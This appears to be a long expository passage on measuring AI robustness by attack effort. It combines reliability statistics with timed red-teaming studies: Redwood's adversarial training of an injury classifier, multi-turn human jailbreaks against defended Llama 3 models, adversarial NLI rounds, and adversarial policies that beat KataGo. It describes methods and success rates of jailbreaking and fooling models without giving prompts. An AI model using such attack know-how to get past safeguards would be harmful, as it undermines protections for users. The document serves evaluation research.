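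Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but most of the confidence then comes from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours, after testing it for only a thousand. One prior that gives this result put the chance at 46% before the test, so the thousand hours added four percentage points. Readers later thought the two researchers had set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In 2011 they replied that they had set no such limit, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that testers can feasibly collect.

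### Using prior evidence cautiously

Testers rarely start from ignorance, however. They may know how the developers built the system or how similar ones have performed. But it is difficult to turn that knowledge into a complete prior, which requires a probability for every possible failure rate. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires much less. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic result among all priors consistent with them.

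Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious goal ε, and wants to claim that it is at most b, which is a less demanding level. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as it can be. After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

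Take a goal of one failure in ten million requests and a claim of one in a million.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | none |

Good prior evidence greatly reduces the number of trials an assessor needs, but only an assessor who was nearly convinced at the start needs very few. A sceptical assessor needs more trials than the three-over-n rule requires.

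Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, apply the same approach to the chance that a system will complete its next m uses without failing. If an assessor is 90% sure that the system meets the one-in-ten-million goal and has no other beliefs, the chance of completing the next million requests without failure is at least 81% before any testing. By their formula, a million clean trials raise this lower bound to 88%. More testing can never raise it above 90.5%, because the assessor has not ruled out a failure probability exactly at the goal. Salako and Muhammad also warn that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

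Clean results can even count against a system if the trials may be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually become less confident as clean trials accumulate. To take an extreme example, a system that fails independently on one request in ten million has a 37% chance of passing ten million trials. A system that spends a thousandth of its life in episodes where every request fails has a 99.9% chance of passing, if the episodes last much longer than the test. A clean result is therefore almost three times as likely from the worse system. Red-team prompts that all cover the same few topics carry a similar risk, because the failures may be concentrated in other topics.

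### A bound that uses the number of faults

A tester who can estimate how many faults a system has can limit its failure rate without knowing how often each fault causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, restate a result they first published in 1996. Take a fault that causes failures at rate r, and suppose programmers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives a period t of testing is e^(−rt). If it survives, it goes on causing failures at rate r, so its expected contribution to the failure intensity after the test is

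r e^(−rt)

A fault with a high r has almost certainly gone by then, and one with a low r hardly matters. The worst fault lies in between. The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rt) e^(−rt), which is zero at r = 1/t. Substituting that value gives the largest possible contribution, 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. If the system started with N faults, then

expected failure intensity after time t ≤ N/(et)

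After 100 hours of testing and repair, a system that started with 40 faults will have an expected intensity of at most 0.15 failures per hour, or about one every seven hours. Guaranteeing an intensity below one failure per thousand hours takes up to 14,700 hours of testing.

The bound limits an average. A fault of the worst possible size has a 37% chance of surviving the test and adding 1/t to the failure rate, and a 63% chance of adding nothing. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate how much testing would guarantee an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. With one initial fault it takes 298 hours, with two 821, and with five 2,437. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion needs 1,000 failure-free hours for the same result, so knowing that there are few faults can greatly reduce the testing needed.

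Like most growth models, the bound assumes stable use and immediate, perfect repair. It also assumes that different faults affect different inputs. If repair is slow and each fault causes d failures before somebody fixes it, the bound becomes Nd/(et). The security engineer Ross Anderson writes in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, which would make the bound eight times as high.

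For a language model, the main obstacle is that nobody can reliably estimate N. Testers of conventional software can at least estimate N from past projects, and knowing something about the sizes of the faults helps further. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic bound for programs whose fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve.

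### Why the wait grows with the time already spent

The worst case assumes that every fault has the most harmful size for the amount of testing done so far. A large system can stay fairly close to this worst case for a long time because it has faults of every size, and some are always near the most harmful size.

A program might have one fault that causes a failure once an hour on average, another that does so every ten hours, a third every hundred hours, and so on without end. After 10 hours of testing and repair, the expected failure intensity is one failure every 21 hours. After 100 hours it is one every 213 hours, and after 1,000 hours it is one every 2,130 hours. Each tenfold increase in testing removes roughly one more fault and makes the system ten times as reliable.

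Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, give the general version. Suppose the number of faults with rates between r and r + dr is (k/r)dr, which puts equal numbers of faults into each factor of ten. The expected failure intensity after time t is then

∫ r (k/r) e^(−rt) dr = k ∫ e^(−rt) dr = k/t

The expected wait for the next failure is therefore roughly t/k, which is proportional to the time already spent, t. The chance that any one fault survives falls exponentially with t, but the sum over all faults falls as a power of t. Brady and colleagues argue that k/t is also an upper limit on the failure rate for any mix of faults, with k smaller than the initial number of faults, and that large systems stay near this limit over a wide range of t.

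The claim that systems stay near the limit is less certain, because it depends on the distribution of fault sizes. Brady and colleagues report that in IBM's records the density of faults followed 1/r among the rarer faults but r^(−1.5) among the more frequent ones. With r^(−1.5), the same integral gives a failure intensity that falls as 1/√t, so the expected wait for the next failure grows only with the square root of testing time. Littlewood and Strigini's records from a command and control system are closer to this pattern. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew by a factor of 11.7 and the estimated mean time to the next failure by a factor of 3.6, which is close to the square root of 11.7 (3.4).

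A power law also appears when the mixture is across systems or attackers. Suppose each attacker succeeds at a constant rate r, and r varies between attackers according to a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, much as the failure rate varies between repairs in the Littlewood-Verrall model. The share of attackers who have not yet succeeded by time t is the average of e^(−rt):

∫ e^(−rt) · b^a r^(a−1) e^(−br)/Γ(a) dr

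Here Γ(a) is the constant that makes the gamma distribution add up to one. Multiplying the two exponentials gives e^(−(b+t)r), so the integral has the same form as before with b + t in place of b, and its value is

(b/(b + t))^a

For large t this is close to (b/t)^a, a power law. With a = 1 and b = 10 hours, half of the attackers have not succeeded after 10 hours, a tenth after 90 hours, and a hundredth after 990 hours. If they all had the same constant rate and half still succeeded within 10 hours, only 0.2% would be left at 90 hours. The combined hazard is a/(b + t), which falls steadily because faster attackers tend to succeed first and leave the slower ones, even though each attacker's own rate stays constant. Studies that pool attacks on language models also find power laws, and a mixture of this kind is one possible explanation.

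A long wait for the next failure can also come from a narrow search. Brady and colleagues consider a team that tests only 1/K of a uniform program. Its t tests affect that part as much as Kt random tests would affect the whole program. If K is ten, the team waits ten times as long for a failure as it would have after spreading the same effort over the whole program, but nine tenths of the program remains untested. Brady and colleagues add that when one tester passes "tested" software to another, the second often finds important bugs quite quickly.

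### One attacker against a defender who must find everything

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses a similar model to argue that attackers have a built-in advantage. In the model, a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year, and Brian, the defender, can test for 10 million. According to Anderson, Paddy finds one bug in the first year and Brian finds 100,000, but the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10%.

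Two of these figures are ten times too high under Anderson's assumptions. A million bugs at one failure per billion hours each produce one failure per thousand hours in total, so Paddy does find one bug a year on average. Brian's 10 million hours produce about 10,000 discoveries, and the chance that one of them is Paddy's bug is 1%. Anderson's two figures would be about right if Brian had 100 million hours. Anderson also writes that Brian will have found the bug after ten years, but the chance by then is only 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. Brian would need about 69 years for an even chance. The corrected figures make the attacker's advantage larger. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson uses the same million bugs with a defender who has a million hours, and correctly concludes that the defender has very little chance of finding a particular bug first.

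The most important assumption is that all the bugs are equally hard to find. Brian's year of work removes only 1% of them, so Paddy's task is hardly any harder than before. If the bugs vary in difficulty as in the k/t law, the easy ones are found first, and Paddy and Brian tend to find the same ones. After Brian's 10 million hours, the failure intensity is k divided by 10 million, and Paddy can expect to find k/10,000 new bugs in a year. For that to be even one bug, k would have to be 10,000, which means about 23,000 bugs for each tenfold increase in difficulty. So Anderson's example describes a system whose bugs are all rare, and the growth law that Anderson helped to derive is much more favorable to a defender with far more resources. This still assumes that both sides search in the same way. An attacker with a new method can look for bugs that the defender's methods miss.

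Anderson considers several things that could help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy, the attacker, needs about 100 volunteers to keep finding them at the same rate, which is still far less effort than the defence requires. One repair might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler could for a whole class of memory errors. The defender could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely. Retraining a language model might similarly remove many failures at once, but isolating a small critical part is difficult because the same parameters handle both harmless and forbidden requests.

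The defender can also gain from better access. Suppose testers with the source code find bugs λ times as fast as outsiders without it. Anderson shows that under the k/t law, if these testers do all the testing, outsiders face a failure rate λ times lower than the testers do. If the testers work under the same restrictions as the outsiders, λ cancels out and the failure rate is k/t again. A search that finds nothing is therefore stronger evidence when the testers have privileged access than when outsiders search for equally long, provided that attackers don't get the same access.

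### The chance that the next test finds something new

A tester who has found some failures can estimate the chance of meeting a new kind without knowing how many kinds there are. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking in the Second World War. If n tests have produced f₁ kinds of result that appeared exactly once, the *Good-Turing estimate* is

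chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n

To see why, suppose any one of the n tests had come last. It would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other test had produced that kind, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n tests. If 1,000 attack attempts produce twelve kinds of failure, five of which appeared only once, the next attempt has about a 0.5% chance of revealing a thirteenth kind, so the tester should expect to need about 200 more attempts to find one.

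If a search has found no failures, the estimated chance of finding one is zero, which is too optimistic to be useful. Marcel Böhme and colleagues have dealt with this problem in *fuzzing*, the automatic testing of programs with large numbers of generated inputs. They count something that every input produces, such as the parts of the program's code that it reaches, instead of counting failures. If the first appearance of an error also counts as something new, the chance of finding an error can't be greater than the chance of finding anything new. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding something new therefore serves as an upper bound on the chance of finding an error, which they call the *residual risk* of stopping the search. For a language model, a tester would need a comparable way to classify harmless answers, and the result would depend on how fine the classification was.

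The estimate is justified only if any of the tests could equally well have come last. A *greybox* fuzzer breaks this condition because it keeps inputs that reached new code and builds later ones from them. Its chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the search, but the estimate averages in the weaker early tests. In 2021, Böhme and colleagues found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might need to search many times longer to reach the estimated risk. Böhme and colleagues proposed new estimators that account for this *adaptive bias*.

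Human red teamers and automated attackers of language models adapt in the same way. Suppose an attacker makes 9,990 blind attempts that fail completely, then notices a partly successful answer and starts to build on it. The three-over-n rule puts the success rate below 0.03%, but the next attempt might have a 5% chance of working. Repeating successes can also distort the estimated chance of finding a new kind of failure. In the earlier example, five kinds of failure had appeared only once. If the attacker tries one variation on each and all five work, every kind has now appeared at least twice, and the estimate falls from 0.5% to zero although the attacker has not explored anything new.

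A tester can restore the conditions for the three-over-n rule by stopping the search, holding the attack method it found constant, and running that method on fresh, randomly chosen requests. If the method fails in all 300 of 300 runs, its success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The attacker may still find a better method later, and these runs don't bound that method's success rate.

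## Timed experiments with human attackers

Statistical theory can't show how a human attacker's chance of success changes during a search, but experimenters can study this by giving several people the same target and timing them. Littlewood and colleagues called for controlled experiments of this kind in 1993, when they proposed measuring security by effort instead of time.

### Effort instead of time

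Their proposal splits a security forecast into two parts, the chance of a breach for a given amount of effort and the amount of effort attackers will put in over a given period. They treat only the first as a property of the system, but an owner needs both to estimate the chance of going a year without a breach. If each further hour of attack is equally likely to succeed and a breach takes 50 hours on average, a system that attracts 5 hours of attack a year has a 90% chance of avoiding a breach that year, while one that attracts 100 hours has a 14% chance.

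Effort also includes things that the time spent attacking the target doesn't measure. An attacker may practise on a different system before touching the target. A bribe takes almost no time, but a larger one is more likely to work.

Failed attempts can also make later attempts easier. Suppose an attacker guesses among n equally likely passwords and never repeats a guess. After m failures, the chance that the next guess works is 1/(n − m). With 1,000 passwords, it rises from 0.1% at the start to 1% after 900 failures. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the attacker could sell the list of failed guesses to someone else, who would then need less effort.

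Attackers and owners may also reasonably disagree about the chance of a breach. Attackers know what they will try but not whether it will work. Owners don't know what attackers will try and may not notice every breach. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an owner could compare the breaches they noticed during a test with all that occurred. An owner who missed half of them would have reason to correct later estimates, much as a u-plot can be used to correct a growth model.

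They left open whether a group that deliberately divides up the approaches does better than people working independently. They advised starting with modestly secure systems, because only those would produce enough breaches to study.

### Students attacking a university network

Some of the same researchers soon ran a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) wrote that they believed it was the first of its kind. Over seven weeks, thirteen computer engineering students attacked a working network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server, on which they all had ordinary user accounts. They had to report their plans before each attack, the time they spent during it, and what they had gained afterwards. The experimenters forbade them to work together. At first there was no end date,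 because a deadline might have changed how the students behaved, but the experimenters set one after five weeks because the students were doing so little.

The students submitted 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first few days. All nine students who tried the most common method succeeded. Some then stopped taking part, apparently disappointed that the system had been so easy to break. On a graph of breaches against calendar time, their loss of interest would look like an improvement in security.

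The working time needed for a breach varied widely between students. Some of this variation was real. One student, for example, had to look up the details of a method that most others could use immediately. The rest came from poor records, since some students counted planning time and others counted only time at the computer. Many also worked on several attacks at once and found it hard to work out how much time they had spent on each.

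Computer time made effort even harder to measure. One student's program ran for about 24 hours on 22 workstations, or 528 machine-hours, while the student only had to set it up and check the results. Olovsson and colleagues found no clear way to combine machine time and human time into one figure.

Experiments like this one led to the theory in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996), which divides an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed, and any breach is mostly luck. In the standard attack phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative attack phase, they have to invent new methods, and their chance of success falls. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, so the theory includes both of the opposing tendencies that Littlewood and colleagues had described.

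*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) hypothesizes that the intrusion process has three phases, called learning, standard and innovative. It reports that breaches in the standard phase were statistically equivalent and that the times between them were exponentially distributed, so traditional reliability models might apply to that phase. The exponential result does not extend to the other two phases.

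As a made-up example, suppose an attacker averages one breach per 100 hours in the learning phase, which lasts 10 hours, one per 5 hours in the standard phase, which lasts 20, and one per 100 hours again in the innovative phase. A test that stops after 10 hours has a 90% chance of finding no breaches. A test of 30 hours finds about four on average, and another 70 hours adds fewer than one. Depending on the phase, an evaluator could measure the mean time between breaches as 5 hours or 100 hours for the same system.

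The same group also timed students attacking a network of personal computers. In *On the modelling of preventive security based on a PC network intrusion experiment*, Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) use the experiment to investigate whether such data are suitable for modelling.

Hannes Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, tested the exponential assumption on all the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one. For the time to the first intrusion, a Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail, fitted better. The intervals between intrusions on the same computer also tended to get shorter, which is the opposite of reliability growth.

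Holm's results do not rule out a constant hazard for each computer. If these hazards vary between computers as described earlier for a mixture of attackers, the time to the first intrusion follows a form of Pareto distribution. Holm also measured calendar time, not effort, so a long wait may mean only that nobody was attacking.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research timed people attacking a language model under much tighter controls. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system to add one sentence to a short passage of fan fiction without injuring any of the characters. One language model wrote the sentence, and a second, the *classifier*, blocked it if it seemed to describe an injury. The system failed when the classifier let through a sentence that described an injury. The classifier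 had 304 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

Ziegler and colleagues tried to make the classifier more reliable by *adversarial training*, which means finding inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. The first round added 1,492 misleading training examples that contractors wrote by hand. The second added 12,514 paraphrases of those examples, generated by OpenAI's GPT-3. By then the contractors were finding the work harder, so Ziegler and colleagues gave them a software tool that suggested edits, which they used to write the 4,904 examples added in the third round. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so the training set stayed the same size.

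Contractors then spent 14 days attacking four classifiers with the tool: the baseline and the versions trained after each round. Each day Ziegler and colleagues gave each contractor a different classifier, in random order and without revealing which one it was. They divided the time about equally between the classifiers, because contractors might be better at attacking some than others. Working on one classifier for a whole day gave contractors a chance to learn its particular weaknesses. They stopped counting time after five minutes of inactivity. Two other contractors checked each success, and a third settled disagreements.

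Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successes, which is the standard estimate under the constant-hazard model. In a smaller test, contractors also attacked the first and last classifiers without the tool.

| Classifier | Minutes per success with the tool | Minutes per success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 (12 to 14) | 20 (16 to 24) |
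| After all three rounds | 26 (24 to 29) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The 44-minute estimate is the least certain. Under the constant-hazard model, about 26 successes would give its interval of 31 to 67 minutes.

Adversarial training doubled the time attackers needed with the tool and multiplied it by 2.2 (interval 1.5 to 3.5) without the tool. The tool reduced the time by 35% on the baseline and 41% on the final classifier, so comparing times is misleading unless both sets of attackers had the same help. Timing the baseline without the tool and the final classifier with it would have given 20 and 26 minutes, and training would have appeared to add only 30%. Timing the baseline with the tool and the final classifier without it would have given 13 and 44 minutes, making the final classifier look more than three times as hard to break.

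The two methods of attack gave fairly similar estimates of how much harder the classifier had become to attack. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, the ratio ranged from 2.5 to 20 depending on the attack. Redwood's estimates were more likely to be similar because both methods involved people rewriting stories, and the final classifier had trained on examples from both. A very different attack might have given a different ratio.

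### Everyday reliability and the severity of failures

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often the classifiers failed on ordinary text. They collected 100,033 new story continuations, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two of these, and the version trained on handwritten examples missed three. The effort needed to find a failure had doubled, but reliability on ordinary text had not measurably changed.

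Two or three misses are too few to show whether everyday reliability changed. The baseline would need to miss about 46 injuries to give an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved the miss rate, assuming that the two classifiers' misses are unrelated. At the observed rate, that would take 2.3 million continuations. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the whole system let through about 30 injuries per million outputs with the baseline and 22 with the final classifier, but both confidence intervals started at zero. They attributed much of the low rate to very strict filtering, which blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences but had little effect on the quality of the stories.

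Deliberate attack finds failures much faster than reading ordinary output does. At 30 failures per million outputs, a person reading one output every five seconds would need about 46 hours on average to find a failure, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. But the contractors looked for inputs that differ from those in ordinary use, so the change in their search time can't be converted into a change in the everyday failure rate.

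Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the examples that had fooled the others, which gives some indication of whether retraining had introduced new faults. The final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. The examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, which suggests that most of its faults were left over from those versions.

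The examples that contractors found to fool the more heavily trained classifiers also tended to be less severe. This finding comes from one researcher, who rated ten examples for each classifier on a ten-point scale without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst of the ten for the baseline referred to a character's only remaining hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied that a character's father was dead. If contractors had needed to find equally serious injuries for both classifiers, the time they took would probably have more than doubled.

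Milder failures are also harder to judge. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.39% of the ordinary ones. If a tenth of the accepted successes against the final classifier were not injuries, the time would be 29 minutes instead of 26.

Redwood's own researchers used the tool to find more serious classifier failures than the contractors did, with examples involving direct injuries. This was partly because the researchers followed different rules of thumb. An evaluator who had only the contractors' results might have concluded that the remaining failures were mostly borderline cases.

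### How time limits distort the average

An average search time that leaves out unsuccessful searches is too low, and a fixed time limit can also hide differences between systems. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red teamers attack four defended versions of a Llama 3 model. They used 240 forbidden requests and allowed at most 30 minutes per attempt, with up to three people trying each request independently. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Defences with lower attack success rates did not consistently have longer or shorter average times.

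The time limit helps to explain this. If the hazard is constant with mean m, and L is the time limit, the average time of the successful attacks is

m − L/(exp(L/m) − 1)

With a 30-minute limit and an m of 30 minutes, 63% of attacks succeed, and the successful ones take 12.5 minutes on average. If the system becomes twice as hard to break, so that m rises to 60 minutes, 39% succeed, but the average rises only to 13.8 minutes. With this limit, the average can never exceed 15 minutes, however strong the system is.

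Two of the four defences had averages above that limit, at 16.5 and 17.3 minutes. A mixture of easy and hard requests can't explain this, because it would lower the average. The red teamers may have become more likely to succeed as they learned about the model during the half hour, or the recorded times may include writing up the attack.

Including the time spent on unsuccessful attempts can greatly change the result. Attackers broke Cygnet, the defence with the 16.5-minute average, on 169 of 240 requests (70.4%). If they spent one full half-hour attempt on each of the other 71, the average rises to 29 minutes per success.

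The difference was much larger in a separate experiment by Li and colleagues on a model trained to forget hazardous biological knowledge. The red teamers had no time limit per attack and spent 240 hours on 43 questions. The average successful attack took 20.5 minutes, but even if they had succeeded on all 43 questions, they would have spent 5.6 hours per success, about 16 times as long. Li and colleagues suggest that the red teamers' lack of biological training made the task harder.

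### Differences between attackers

The ranking of defences may differ between human and automated attacks. Li and colleagues' human red teamers broke Cygnet more often than one of the other defences, even though Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better. On the three defences that Li and colleagues tested directly with both kinds of attack, the humans' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

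Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found the reverse on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Their automated search found 47 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for manual testing by experts. Both had the same number of queries, so a message an expert had considered for several minutes counted as much as one generated by a program. Li and colleagues limited their human attackers by time. The two studies also used different models and attacks, but measuring effort in queries rather than time could by itself change which kind of attacker appears stronger.

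Differences between attackers can also be mistaken for differences between systems. Suppose attackers' typical search times follow a log-normal distribution in which about two thirds of people are within a factor of two of the median. An evaluator measures each person's typical time precisely and takes the geometric mean for a team of five. If two such teams test the same system, one team's mean will be at least double the other's in about one comparison in nine. Longer testing by the same ten people would not help, because the error comes from who is on each team.

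Redwood largely avoided this problem by having the same contractors attack every classifier. A fast contractor then shortens the times for all the classifiers, so much of the effect cancels out when an evaluator compares them. Contractors may also get faster as the experiment goes on, and random ordering helps to keep this from favouring one classifier. Both protections are missing when an evaluator compares one team's time on this year's model with another team's time on last year's.

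## Effort to find a failure as a measure of generality

Some researchers see a long search for an AI system's failures as a sign of generality, meaning the ability to handle problems that nobody prepared the system for. They argue that a system is becoming more general if people have to work increasingly hard to find a task that is easy for them but defeats the system. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes their goal in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI.

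An adversarial Turing test applies a similar idea to conversation. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judge knows how such machines tend to fail and chooses questions to expose those failures. The time the judge needs is a form of attack effort, and the person provides the human baseline. A judge who guesses will be right half the time, so one quick correct answer is weak evidence that the machine failed.

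### Fooling a language model in three rounds

Some of the most direct data on this kind of effort come from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), in which crowdworkers were paid to fool models at *natural language inference*. This task is to judge from a short passage whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each worker received a passage and one of these three labels, and wrote a statement that deserved the label but that the model might get wrong. If the model labeled it correctly, the worker could see how confident the model had been and try again, up to a limit. Other people then checked each apparent success.

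After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the examples collected so far, which the workers then attacked. The first two rounds used passages from Wikipedia. The third added news, fiction and other kinds of text, so that round's Wikipedia results are the best ones to compare with the earlier rounds.

| Round | Tries allowed | Share of statements that were verified errors | Mean tries (median) | Mean seconds per verified error (median) |
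|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18.3% | 3.4 (2) | 199 (125) |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1% | 6.4 (4) | 355 (189) |
| 3, all passages | 10 | 8.6% | 6.4 (4) | 284 (157) |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 10 | 6.9% | 7.4 (5) | 337 (190) |

Effort clearly rose between the first and second rounds. The mean number of tries almost doubled and the mean time went up by 78%. From the second round to the third, on Wikipedia passages, workers needed 16% more tries, but the median time hardly changed and the mean time fell by 5%.

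Even the first increase may not be entirely due to a better model, because the limit on tries doubled at the same time. Suppose workers fool a model on their second try for half of the passages and never fool it on the rest. They make seven tries per success with a limit of five tries per passage and twelve with a limit of ten, although the model is the same. In the actual data, the number of statements per verified error rose from 5.5 to 12.4, so the new limit could explain much of the increase. Nie and colleagues also raised the pay as the rounds got harder, which may have attracted better or more persistent workers and made the later models look weaker than they were.

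Test scores suggest that the models learned more about the kinds of example people had already found than about the task in general. Nie and colleagues set aside a test set from each round. When they trained BERT, the model from the first round, on examples from the first two rounds, its accuracy rose from 29% to 45% on the second round's test, but only from 29% to 33% on the third's, which is what random guessing would give. The third test was especially hard because it included new kinds of text and workers had chosen its examples to fool models trained on the same two rounds.

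*Dynabench* (2021) turned this method into a public platform where people test current models over many rounds. It proposed measuring progress by the error rate against human testers, on the grounds that stronger models with fewer weaknesses will have lower rates. One divided by the error rate is the average number of attempts per failure, so using this measure also means judging a model by the effort needed to find its failures. The measure depends on the quality of the testers and the difficulty of the passages staying constant, a condition Nie and colleagues had stated for their own error rates.

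### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. The third consists of small video games with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the design principle of all three as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

Each version of ARC-AGI has lasted a shorter time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and the best entry in the 2024 contest scored only 53.5%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest score on ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, rose from 24% that year to 91.25% in December 2026. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about five months. The leading models scored below 1% at its release in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues,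 2026) gives the best verified score in July as 7.78%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 99.9%.

Astra got that score with software that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, it scored 62.7%. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard software, 81.2%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that Frieder built on an open model. The system ran offline on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

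The tasks also take people longer than they used to. An average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds and an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle about 5 minutes, while the median successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took 8.1 minutes. This is some evidence for the argument from effort, because it suggests that designers are running out of quick tasks that AI fails. But the designers also wanted to test new abilities, such as exploration, which take longer to show.

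Making ARC-AGI-3 required an in-house game studio. The foundation had 486 people play 414 candidate games for a total of 428 hours, and kept 135 games. That is about three candidates and three hours of human play per game kept, not counting the developers' time. The foundation reports that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. New ideas were scarce because each game had to differ from existing ones and still be solvable by people without instructions. The difficulty can't have been that AI kept solving the candidates, since the best models were still scoring below 1%.

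The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to release it in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test for an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people may not find such tasks easy, in which case the test will no longer measure the gap in Chollet's criterion.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go provides the clearest case of a very capable system with failures that people took years to notice. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. These attackers play badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but they lead KataGo into serious blunders. The table gives the computation used to train each attacker, measured in GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor). Training KataGo took over 15,000 GPU-days.

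| Attacker | Training in GPU-days | Version of KataGo | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | Without look-ahead search | 99.9% |
| Second | 2,223 | Patched against the first attacker, with superhuman search | 95.7% |
| Second, after more training | 1,155 more | Retrained against the second attacker, with the same amount of search | 47% |

The first attacker used 0.13% of KataGo's training computation and the second 14%. These totals cover training to final strength, so each attacker's first win will have come sooner. More search helped KataGo, but the second attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. A Go expert on the team learned the same strategy from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

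KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the second attack. The attacker then won none of its 50 games against one of the retrained versions, but its win rate recovered after it trained further. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate now took more computation, and thought that much more of this training by KataGo's developers might eventually mean that exploiting KataGo would take too much computation to be practical.

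*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) later tested versions of KataGo that had received more than twice as much of this training. A new attacker exploited a different weakness and won 91% of its games against the strongest version from the end of 2023, though it won less often when KataGo searched further ahead. Training against one attack therefore made that attack take more effort, but left KataGo vulnerable to another.

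Within Go, beating these attackers fits Chollet's description of a task that is easy for people and hard for the machine. Players had used KataGo to practise and to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Anyone who judged KataGo's robustness by how long ordinary players had gone without finding such a weakness would have greatly overestimated it. Go is only one game, but people could mistake undiscovered failures for rare ones in any system. Tests of released language models have also found no correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks.

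### What a short or long search can mean

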